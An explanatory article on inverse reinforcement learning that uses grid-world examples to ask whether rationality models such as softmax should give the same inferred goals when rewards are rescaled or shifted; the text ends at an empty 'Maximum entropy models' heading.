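# Affine invariance as a design criterion for rationality models in inverse reinforcement learning

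## How inverse reinforcement learning infers intent from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and adds that control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control". *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three early algorithms.

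People use IRL when the reward is hard to write down or is itself what they want to learn. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know the trade-off between risk and benefit behind physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest real-world application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

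When inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used only to imitate an expert, the inferred reward can be wrong about the expert's motives as long as the imitation is good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from using IRL to understand an agent, where the inferred reward must capture the agent's true intentions as faithfully as possible. Understanding an agent depends heavily on the rationality model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each action for an agent with a given reward. One can require this rule to be affine invariant, meaning that the inferred intent stays the same when every reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by the same constant.

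### A small grid world

Take a board of nine squares, three by three, with an agent that moves one square at a time. The squares are the states. In each state the agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. The transitions are the rule for where an action leads, and here they are simple: the agent moves one square in the chosen direction, or stays put if it walks into the edge of the board. (In general the transitions are probabilities, since a robot told to go left sometimes slips.)

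The reward function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each state and action. On this board, the goal square in the top-right corner is worth 1 and every other square is worth 0. The agent collects the reward of the square it is on at every time step, and the process never ends, so an agent that reaches the corner can keep bumping into the wall and collect 1 each step. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) use rewards of the same form in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, with a positive constant C at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the same paper, they argue for affine invariance as a property of the rationality model.

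Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward n steps from now is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. Staying in the corner forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent one, two or three steps from the corner can get 9, 8.1 or 7.29 respectively. The states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

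A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. To compare single actions one needs a finer quantity. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

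Here R(s) is the reward of the present state, s′ is the next state, and V*(s′) is the Q-value of the best action there. If the agent is in the centre of the board, two steps from the goal, going up takes it to a square worth 9, so the Q-value of going up is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going right has the same Q-value. Going down or left takes it to a square three steps from the goal, worth 7.29, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561. A wrong step adds only two moves, because the definition assumes that the agent behaves perfectly from the next step on.

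The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the best action in the same state, so it is never positive. In the centre square, up and right have an advantage of 0, and down and left have an advantage of −1.539.

### From actions back to the goal

The observer knows the board and the transitions but not the reward. The observer also has a log of state-action pairs: in the centre square the agent went up, and in the top-middle square it went right. Kang points out that the problem is an inverse one because the log contains no rewards.

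Many reward functions besides one that rewards reaching the top-right corner could explain two steps toward it. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including this one. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. More data does not remove it, because even when the observer knows the whole policy, a large set of reward functions makes that policy optimal. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) concluded that the output should be a probability distribution over reward functions, since a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single one.

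To get such a distribution, the observer needs a rationality model, which specifies how likely the logged actions are under each candidate reward. Rawat and Rust note that an optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state, so the variation in real agents' behaviour has to come from outside the theory of optimal choice. Assuming strict optimality also gives probability zero to any reward under which the agent ever took a suboptimal action.

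The observer also cannot work out from the data alone how rational the agent is. Suppose the top-right corner is worth −1 to the agent, and the agent reliably does the opposite of what is good for it. It walks to the corner, exactly as a rational agent that likes the corner would. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a result of Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a preference for simpler explanations does not separate the sensible explanation from the perverse one. The observer therefore has to supply some assumption about how the agent's wants are linked to its choices.

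Given one, the rest is Bayes' rule. Let g stand for a candidate goal square, p(g) for its prior probability, and π(a | s, g) for the probability that the rationality model gives to action a in state s when the goal is g. After a log D of state-action pairs (s_d, a_d), the posterior probability of the goal is

$$P(g \mid D) = \frac{p(g)\prod_d \pi(a_d \mid s_d, g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\prod_d \pi(a_d \mid s_d, g')}$$

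The product over single choices assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the agent follows one policy and does not change it in response to its earlier actions. The transition probabilities are the same under every candidate goal, so they cancel out of the formula. Šošić and colleagues apply the same formula separately to each stretch of behaviour that shares a subgoal. For rewards of any shape, one replaces g with a reward function R. The logic is the same, but the sum in the denominator becomes an integral that usually cannot be computed exactly. Ramachandran and Amir draw random samples from the posterior instead, and Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with a neural network.

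People may also infer each other's goals from their actions by Bayesian inference of this kind, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning*.

### The softmax model

By far the most common choice for π is the softmax model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(beta times its Q-value):

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a \mid g)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a' \mid g)\right)}$$

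The number beta sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. (Papers also call it the rationality coefficient, the confidence or the temperature parameter.) In the centre square, with the goal in the top-right corner, the model gives these probabilities:

| Action | Q-value | Advantage | beta = 0 | beta = 1 | beta = 3 | beta without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8.1 | 0 | 25% | 41.2% | 49.5% | 50% |
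| Right | 8.1 | 0 | 25% | 41.2% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Down | 6.561 | −1.539 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Left | 6.561 | −1.539 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

At beta = 0, the agent chooses at random, regardless of what it wants. As beta grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect optimiser that always chooses the best action, or chooses with equal probability among those tied for best.

Beta also governs how much an observer learns from each step. Suppose beta is 1 and the goal is one of the four corners, each with a prior probability of 25 per cent. The first observed step, up from the centre, has a probability of 0.412 if the goal is in either top corner and 0.088 if it is in either bottom corner, so the probability of each top corner rises to 41 per cent. The second step, right from the top-middle square, has a probability of 0.566 if the goal is top right, 0.102 if it is top left, 0.366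 if it is bottom right (because going right is also a sensible way to get there) and 0.092 if it is bottom left. Multiplying these by the updated probabilities and normalising gives a posterior of 74 per cent for the top-right corner, 13 for the top left, 10 for the bottom right and 3 for the bottom left.

If beta were 0, the observer would have learned nothing from the same two steps, and each of the four corners would still have a probability of 25 per cent. In the limit of very large beta, the top-right corner would already have a probability of 100 per cent. One further step down, out of that corner, would then reduce every candidate's probability to zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

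The softmax model is used partly for convenience and partly because theory and a fair amount of evidence support it. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a likelihood that rises with the Q-value, and rises more steeply with greater confidence in the agent. They chose the exponential because it does this and is "easy to reason with". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020) gives a better reason. It assumes that a person settles for good enough, so the expected reward of their choices falls short of the best by some tolerated amount. The most random choice distribution that satisfies this is a softmax, whose beta falls as the tolerated shortfall grows. Choosing the most random distribution, the one with maximum entropy, adds no further assumption about the person.

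Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In their model, the agent always chooses the option with the highest payoff, but each payoff includes a random shock that the outsider cannot see. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow softmax probabilities from the outsider's perspective. Kang proves that this model and one in which the agent earns a bonus for randomness make identical predictions about observed behaviour when both use the same scale. The Q-values in both models include the value of future shocks or bonuses, so they differ from those defined above, but the choice rule has the same form.

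*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which a softmax likelihood allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations or predicted human actions well. These results are stronger evidence that the model is useful than that people choose according to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, whereas the softmax model treats them as noise.

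Softmax has nonetheless remained the standard model of an imperfect demonstrator. Šošić and colleagues called it the de facto standard in 2018, and Pitis (2026), who derives it from axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, still calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The same model underlies the training of language models on human comparisons between two answers, where standard practice treats beta as a fixed parameter, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work on other kinds of human feedback also typically set beta to a constant, whatever the type or quality of the data.

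### Changing the numbers on the board

The goal square's value of 1 is arbitrary. The goal could have been worth 2, or the empty squares could have been worth 5 and the goal 6. Both changes are positive affine transformations, which replace a reward R with xR + y, where x is greater than 0 and y is any constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example, with x = 1.8 and y = 32. The multiplier x must be positive because x = 0 would give every square the same reward, and x = −1 would make the goal the worst square on the board.

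Šošić and colleagues give the effect on Q-values, which is easy to check by hand. Every Q-value Q becomes xQ + y/(1 − γ), because a constant y at every step for ever adds up to y/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an extra 5 per step is worth 50. For the agent in the centre square:

| Reward function | Goal square | Other squares | Q-value of up | Q-value of down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 6.561 | 1.539 |
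| Doubled | 2 | 0 | 16.2 | 13.122 | 3.078 |
| Plus 5 | 6 | 5 | 58.1 | 56.561 | 1.539 |
| Doubled, plus 5 | 7 | 5 | 66.2 | 63.122 | 3.078 |

Up has a higher Q-value than down in every row, and all four reward functions give the same optimal policy on every square of the board. But the Q-values are very different, and a rationality model takes them as input. Should doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, change what an observer concludes the agent wants?

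## Deciding which changes to the reward should not matter

Šošić and colleagues want a rationality model in which a reward function R and any positive affine transformation of it, xR + y, "give rise to the same intentional representation". That representation is whatever the observer infers about the agent's aims. In their own method, it is a list of subgoals and a record of which one the agent was pursuing at each point.

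Their first reason concerns the multiplier x. Q-values are proportional to the reward at the goal, so in a softmax model with a fixed beta, a larger goal reward concentrates the agent's choices on the best actions. An observer who writes down 2 instead of 1 for the goal square therefore assumes a more competent agent, although the board is no easier and the optimal policy is the same. With beta at 1, the chance of a wrong step from the centre square (down or left) falls from 17.7 to 4.4 per cent. Valuing each candidate goal at 2 also changes the inference from the same two steps as before, up and then right, raising the posterior probability of the top-right corner from 74 to 94 per cent.

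The observer could compensate by halving beta whenever the reward doubles. Šošić and colleagues object that beta is hard to choose because the model provides no reference level for the agent's uncertainty across tasks. The choice has large effects in their application, where a detour looks like a trip to a separate subgoal if beta is high and like a mistake if beta is low.

Their second reason concerns the constant y. If the agent gets an extra 5 on every square, whatever it does, the extra reward carries no information about the task and should not affect which actions seem best. In a task that never ends, the softmax model meets this requirement, because the extra reward adds the same constant to every action's Q-value and that constant cancels out of the softmax formula. They present this as another case in which softmax goes wrong, but it counts instead against other models, such as one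 in which an action's probability is proportional to its Q-value.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, arrived at a similar requirement while trying to measure how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its behaviour. In one of their examples, a mouse always walks towards a piece of cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A softmax model with beta at 1 gives the mouse an 88 per cent chance of walking towards the cheese. Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 raises this to 98 per cent, so the mouse seems more strongly directed at the doubled utility than at the original. They therefore require a measure that stays the same when one rescales or shifts the utility.

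Their measure also stays the same under a negative multiplier, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese and one that always runs to it count as equally goal-directed. This is reasonable for measuring how strongly a goal governs behaviour, but inverse reinforcement learning has to distinguish a goal that the agent likes from one that it hates.

### The argument from utility theory

MacDermott and colleagues justify their requirement by noting that utility functions are usually defined only up to rescaling and translation. This comes from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. An agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance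 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that positive affine transformations of that function are the only ones that leave the preferences unchanged.

Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 6 and 10 to three outcomes. It prefers the middle outcome for certain, worth 6, to a coin flip between the other two, worth 5 on average. Doubling the utilities and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 23, and the agent still prefers the middle outcome, now by 15 to 13. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the agent now prefers the coin flip, worth 50, to the certain 36. Preferences between lotteries therefore determine more than a ranking, but not a unit or a zero point. If a reward function is only a way of writing down such preferences, choosing between R and 2R + 3 is only a choice of unit and zero point, like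 choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because the agent in the theorem never makes a mistake. It always takes the middle outcome over the coin flip, whether their values are 6 and 5 or 15 and 13. A rationality model adds the probability that a fallible agent takes the coin flip instead, and the axioms do not restrict that probability. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms could still make fewer mistakes when the values differ by 2 than when they differ by 1, provided that something outside the preferences gives the numbers a fixed unit.

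In the version of the softmax model where the agent earns a bonus for randomness, the bonus fixes the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues give the bonus a weight of 1/beta, which sets how much reward a given amount of randomness is worth. Doubling the rewards without changing beta makes randomness half as valuable relative to everything else the agent wants, which produces a different agent. A real change of units would also convert the bonus, by halving beta, and the agent's choices would stay the same. A defender of the softmax model can therefore accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in full and still deny that R and 2R describe the same agent, because the two agents have the same preferences but differ in how reliably they act on them.

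Requiring affine invariance is right when the reward's unit is arbitrary, as when an observer writes 1 on the goal square only because it needs some number. The requirement is harder to defend when the unit has a meaning, as money does. Doubling a monetary reward might make the agent take more care, and whether people choose more reliably when more is at stake is an empirical question.

### Same policy, same choices or same conclusion

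A change to the reward can preserve the optimal policy, the choice probabilities of a fallible agent, or the observer's posterior over goals. Skalse and colleagues prove a rule for comparing these kinds of invariance. If one can compute B from A, then every change to the reward that preserves A also preserves B.

If a rationality model always gives the best action the highest probability, the choice probabilities determine the optimal policy, so any change to the reward that preserves the probabilities also preserves the policy. This can fail without that assumption, because a softmax agent with beta = 0 chooses at random even under two reward functions with opposite optimal policies. The converse can also fail, since doubling the rewards preserves the optimal policy but changes the softmax probabilities when beta is positive.

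A model should not have to treat all rewards with the same optimal policy as the same intent. Suppose the two squares next to the goal are worth 0.5 each instead of 0. The optimal policy on the board does not change, because every shortest path to the corner already runs through one of those squares, and no agent would give up 1 per step in the corner to collect 0.5 beside it. But if someone walled off the corner, the new agent would go to one of the neighbouring squares, while the original agent would have no reason to go anywhere. An observer trying to understand what an agent wants should therefore distinguish these two reward functions. Affine invariance allows this, because it treats reward functions as equivalent only if they differ in nothing but unit and zero point.

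The posterior depends on the choice probabilities and the prior. If a model gives the same choice probabilities under R and xR + y, observed behaviour cannot provide evidence for one over the other. When the prior is over goals, as in Šošić and colleagues' method, the change also leaves the posterior over goals the same. The posterior can stay the same even when the choice probabilities change. Suppose the only candidate goals are the top-right and bottom-right corners, and the agent steps right from the centre. Doubling the rewards raises the softmax probability of that step from 41.2 to 47.8 per cent under both candidates, so the posterior stays at 50–50.

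A prior over the reward's numbers can break the invariance even when the rationality model satisfies it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider only rewards between −1 and 1. That set includes the board with a goal worth 1 but not the board with a goal worth 2, so a prior confined to the set would give the doubled version zero probability.

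A normal prior causes a similar problem, though less visibly. Suppose the observer gives each of the nine squares an independent normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the rewards multiplies the prior density by 0.22. Adding 5 to every square multiplies it by about 10⁻⁵¹, because nine values near 5 are very improbable under this prior. Suppose the observer then uses an invariant rationality model to compare two candidates, one with a 1 in the top-right corner and the other with a 2 in the top-left. A step up from the centre fits both equally well, but the posterior favours the top right by 82 to 18, only because the observer happened to use a larger number for the top left.

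The observer can fix this by putting the prior on something that does not depend on the scale. One way is to assign prior probabilities to goals directly. Another is to first convert every candidate reward function to a standard form, for example one where the worst square has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

### When adding a constant is harmless

Multiplying the reward by x does not change the optimal policy in any task, because it multiplies every policy's total reward by the same number. Adding y does not change the optimal policy on the three-by-three board, because the process never ends, so every Q-value rises by y/(1 − γ) and the advantages stay the same. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) derive the same expression in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* and cite the invariance to justify rescaling rewards in their robot experiments, for example to a range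 from −1 to 1 when a robot arm has to reach a target pose. They state without qualification that the optimal policy is invariant to affine transformations of the reward, but their proof sums the constant over an infinite horizon, so it does not cover a task that the agent can end early.

Suppose an agent can leave a building by a one-step path with a total reward of 5 or a three-step path with a total reward of 6, and there is no discounting. It takes the longer path. If we subtract 1 from the reward of every step, the one-step path is worth 4 and the three-step path is worth 3, so the agent takes the shorter one. Subtracting any amount above 0.5 per step has this effect. Adding a positive constant favors longer paths instead. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, shows that adding C to each reward adds C times the episode length to the total. With a positive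 C, the agent may prefer to stay in a maze, or to win at noughts and crosses in as many moves as possible.

The usual way to restore the invariance is to treat the end of the episode as one more state. The agent enters this absorbing state when it leaves the building and stays there for ever, with a reward of 0 at every step. If the constant applies in the absorbing state too, both paths pay it for equally long. Over the first three time steps, the totals are:

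| Reward | One-step path | Three-step path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | Three-step |
| Minus 1 per step until the exit | 4 | 3 | One-step |
| Minus 1 per step, including after the exit | 2 | 3 | Three-step |

From the fourth time step on, the agent is in the absorbing state and receives the same rewards whichever path it took. With discounting, the constant lowers the value of each path by 1/(1 − γ).

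Whether one should do this depends on what the constant stands for. If it is an artefact of how someone wrote down the numbers, it should apply everywhere, including after the exit. But if the agent dislikes being in the building, as it may, the cost ends when it leaves. An observer who sees the agent take the one-step path then learns something, because rewards of 5 and 6 explain the choice only if each step also has a cost, such as 1. Šošić and colleagues' claim that a constant reward carries no information about the task is false in this case, because the constant represents the agent's wish to get out quickly, which is part of its intent.

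Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, ran into the same difficulty when they designed a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only the differences in value between pairs of states. They prove that constant offsets leave these differences and the advantages unchanged, and they argue that the absolute level of the values is irrelevant to behaviour. But a state in which the episode has ended has a value of 0, so the difference in value between it and any other state equals, up to sign, the other state's own value, which their algorithm never learns. They had to rewrite the algorithm's training targets to handle pairs in which one or both episodes had ended.

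### Constant offsets as potential shaping

Adding a constant in a task that never ends is a special case of a larger family of harmless changes. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell studied this family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. One chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds its discounted change to the reward of each step from a state s to a state s′:

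$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel one another except for the potential of the first state, so that

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the agent's comparison between the actions does not change. Setting Φ to −y/(1 − γ) in every state gives a constant reward offset of y. The added term is then (γ − 1)Φ = y, and every Q-value rises by y/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of the offset.

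The formula also explains the problem with exits. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be 0 in any state where the episode has ended, because the rewards there are 0 by definition. The constant potential breaks this rule. If we set it to 0 at the exit and keep −y/(1 − γ) everywhere else, the last step earns an extra y/(1 − γ) instead of y. With y = −1 and γ = 0.9, the reward falls by 1 at each earlier step and by 10 at the last. That 10 is the discounted total the agent would have lost from that step on if it had stayed in the building forever, so the change doesn't affect its choice of path.

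Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than potential shaping and positive linear transformations can make the agent adopt a worse policy. For example, the extra 0.5 on the squares beside the goal was harmless only on a board where the corner was open.

A softmax model with a fixed beta is invariant to all potential shaping, which is more than affine invariance requires, but it is not invariant to positive scaling. If the goal square has a potential of 5 and every other square has 0, the agent gets a bonus of 4.5 for stepping onto the goal, 0.5 instead of 1 for each step it stays there, and −4 for a step that leaves it. Its choice probabilities stay the same on every square, but its preferences about where to start change. Under the original reward, starting on the goal is worth 10 and starting next to it is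 worth 9. Under the shaped reward, starting on the goal is worth 5, while starting next to it is still worth 9 because the agent has yet to collect the bonus. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories are unchanged by positive scaling and by any shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, but not by shaping in general.

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy | Softmax choices, fixed beta | Preferences between lotteries |
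|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | Same | Different | Same |
| Add a constant, task never ends | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a constant until the agent exits | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Any potential shaping | Same | Same | Can differ |
| Add 0.5 beside the goal | Same on this board | Different | Different |

The softmax model distinguishes R from 2R, even though both imply the same preferences between lotteries. It also treats some reward functions as equivalent when they imply different preferences between starting squares. Someone who accepts the argument from utility theory should find both results awkward. The second is hard to avoid, however, because an observer who only watches the agent move around the board never sees it choose where to start.

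### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Data from a softmax agent cannot show whether the scale of the reward matters, because they determine only the product of beta and that scale. An agent with reward R and a beta of 2 behaves exactly like one with reward 2R and a beta of 1, in every state of every task. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that R and 2R predict different error rates when beta is fixed. Enough observations would then show which is correct, but only for the beta that the observer chose before looking at the data.

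Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 that this is a mild case of a much worse problem. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, their word for whatever turns the reward into a policy. It does the job of a rationality model, except that it outputs one definite action per state instead of probabilities. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. They construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy perfectly. Applied to the agent that walks to the top-right corner, they are:

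- The agent wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner produces the walk to the corner regardless.
- The agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes. Each of those moves earns 1 and all others earn 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates every move it makes. Each one earns −1 and all others earn 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

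Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the same constructions apply to its behaviour there. Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude these either, even though they seem contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can build each of the three from the policy itself, so in any reasonable programming language they are close to the simplest explanations possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot rule out the perverse agent that hates the corner it walks to.

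A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to give the size of that effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the realistic account is longer but do not prove it. Even without this conjecture, the observer has a problem, because explanations of similar length can disagree completely about what the agent wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that no observation could supply.

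They exclude the reward's scale and zero point from this problem. They write that this ambiguity is harmless because rescaling does not change the preference ordering. That is right if the planner always picks the best action. If the agent is fallible, the reward's scale trades off against the agent's reliability, and the ambiguity affects the inference as soon as the observer fixes beta.

Affine invariance is an assumption of the kind they call for. It restricts the planner, which must turn R and xR + y into the same behaviour. An experimenter could pay people for correct choices, then double the pay and compare the number of mistakes. But to treat the result as evidence about affine invariance, the experimenter would have to assume that the pay is what the participants want, and that twice the money is worth twice as much to them.

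Affine invariance is also a weak assumption. All three absurd planners satisfy it. One ignores the reward, and the other two depend only on which action has the highest or lowest reward, which a positive affine transformation does not change. A designer who adopts the criterion must still assume separately that the agent tends to choose what is better for it.

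## Testing common rationality models for invariance

To test a rationality model for affine invariance, one changes the reward, solves the task again and compares the results:

1. Choose a task, a reward function R and a set of candidate goals with prior probabilities. Fix all of the model's parameters, including beta.
2. Compute the choice probabilities in every state under R.
3. Compute them again under xR and under R + y, for example with all rewards doubled and then with 1 subtracted from the reward at every step.
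4. Using the same log of actions, compute the posterior over goals under each version. Then repeat this with the change applied to only one of the candidate goals.

Beta has to stay fixed because adjusting it could hide any change of scale. The last step matters because changing every candidate's reward at once can leave the posterior unchanged by symmetry, even though the choice probabilities have changed. A single mismatch shows that a model fails, but showing that it passes requires checking in its formula that x and y cancel for all values.

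### The softmax model

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 8 and 5, and beta is 1. The softmax model gives the actions probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Doubling the rewards doubles the Q-values to 20, 16 and 10 and changes the probabilities to 0.982, 0.018 and less than 0.001. The chance that the agent picks a suboptimal action falls from 12.4 to 1.8 per cent, so the model is not invariant to the scale of the rewards.

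Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers each Q-value by 10, to 0, −2 and −5. The probabilities stay at 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, because a number k that is the same for all actions in a state cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\beta (Q(s,a)-k)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta (Q(s,a')-k)}} = \frac{e^{-\beta k}\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{e^{-\beta k}\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}} = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

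The softmax model therefore passes on offsets, despite the remark by Šošić and colleagues about constant rewards.

The number k can also be the Q-value of the best action, so the formula shows that the softmax model is the same whether it is written with Q-values or, as Skalse and colleagues write it, with advantages. Using advantages doesn't solve the scale problem, because doubling the rewards also doubles the advantages, for example from 0, −2 and −5 to 0, −4 and −10.

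### Reward scale and beta

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number α multiplies every Q-value by α. If one also divides beta by α, the two changes cancel in the exponent:

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot \alpha\, Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q(s,a)$$

Choice data therefore determine only the product of beta and the reward scale. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right value of beta is meaningless until that scale is fixed. This matters for engineers who fine-tune a language model on human comparisons. They often set both the scale of the learned reward and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the ratio of the two matters, so most of the effort spent searching over both is wasted.

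The equivalence makes beta hard to interpret. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, analysed the autumn migrations of 79 white storks to separate what a bird prefers from how consistently it acts on that preference. Without a common reward scale, a bird that seems twice as consistent might only have fitted rewards half as large. They therefore normalised all reward functions to the same size before comparing birds.

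A badly chosen reward scale does harm when the observer writes down rewards by hand and leaves beta at a conventional value such as 1. If the observer instead estimates beta from the data, and the same scale applies to every candidate goal, the estimate compensates for the bad scale.

### Two goals and one step

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and wants to reach either the left end or the right end, with equal prior probability. One step takes it to an end. If that end is its goal, it earns C; otherwise it earns nothing. Either way, the episode is over. A step to the left then has a Q-value of C if the goal is on the left and 0 if the goal is on the right. After the observer sees the agent step left, the odds in favour of the left goal are

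$$\frac{P(\text{left}\mid \text{left goal})}{P(\text{left}\mid \text{right goal})} = \frac{e^{\beta C}/(e^{\beta C}+1)}{1/(e^{\beta C}+1)} = e^{\beta C}$$

With beta at 1, the same observed step gives odds of 2.7 to 1 when C is 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when C is 10. When C is 1, the agent would have to step left in ten separate trials to produce the odds that one step produces when C is 10.

Changing C for only one goal can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the agent steps left in seven trials and right in one. If C is 1 for both goals, the odds favour the left goal by about 400 to 1. If the observer instead sets C to 10 for the left goal and keeps it at 1 for the right, an agent that wants the left goal would step right only once in 22,000 trials. The one observed step to the right is then so unlikely under the left goal that the posterior favours the right goal by 62 to 38.

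### Models that pass on scale

A perfectly optimal agent takes the action worth 10 every time. Doubling the rewards or subtracting a constant doesn't change which action is best, so this model is invariant to both. But its predictions also stay the same under many changes that are not affine, such as the extra 0.5 beside the goal on the three-by-three board. The model also cannot infer a goal from the eight trials in the corridor, because at least one of the observed steps is impossible under each goal.

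Letting the agent err at a fixed rate avoids the impossibility. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses such a model to judge whether a triangle moving through a grid world is heading for one of four balloons or merely reacting to what is in front of it. The agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks randomly among the rest. With ε at 0.1, the three actions have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, whatever the scale or offset of the reward. In the corridor, each step to the left gives odds of 9 to 1 for the left goal, whether C is 1 or 10.

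Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so the likelihood depends only on how many optimal actions the agent took and how many actions were tied for best at each step. With two actions, this range includes agents that err more often than not. Seven steps left and one step right therefore fit a left-seeking agent that erred once exactly as well as a right-seeking agent that erred seven times, and the posterior stays at 50–50. Their grid world has four actions, so an agent usually has several wrong directions to spread its errors over, and a steady walk towards one balloon is still evidence that the agent is seeking it. The observer can fix the two-action case by restricting ε to values below one half.

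The fixed-rate model is invariant, but it ignores how bad a mistake is. The actions worth 8 and 5 are equally likely, although one is 2 worse than the best action and the other is 5 worse. Pitis also points out that the odds between two actions can depend on what else is available. If the action worth 10 is removed, the odds of choosing 8 over 5 rise from 1:1 to 9:1.

Making each action's probability proportional to its raw Q-value keeps some information about the size of mistakes. The probabilities are 10/23, 8/23 and 5/23, or 43.5, 34.8 and 21.7 per cent. Doubling the rewards doubles both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this model also passes on scale. But it fails badly on offsets. Adding 5 per step raises the Q-values to 60, 58 and 55, and the probabilities flatten to 34.7, 33.5 and 31.8 per cent. Subtracting 1 per step gives Q-values of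 0, −2 and −5, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 28.6 and 71.4 per cent, which makes the worst action the most likely.

### Maximum entropy models

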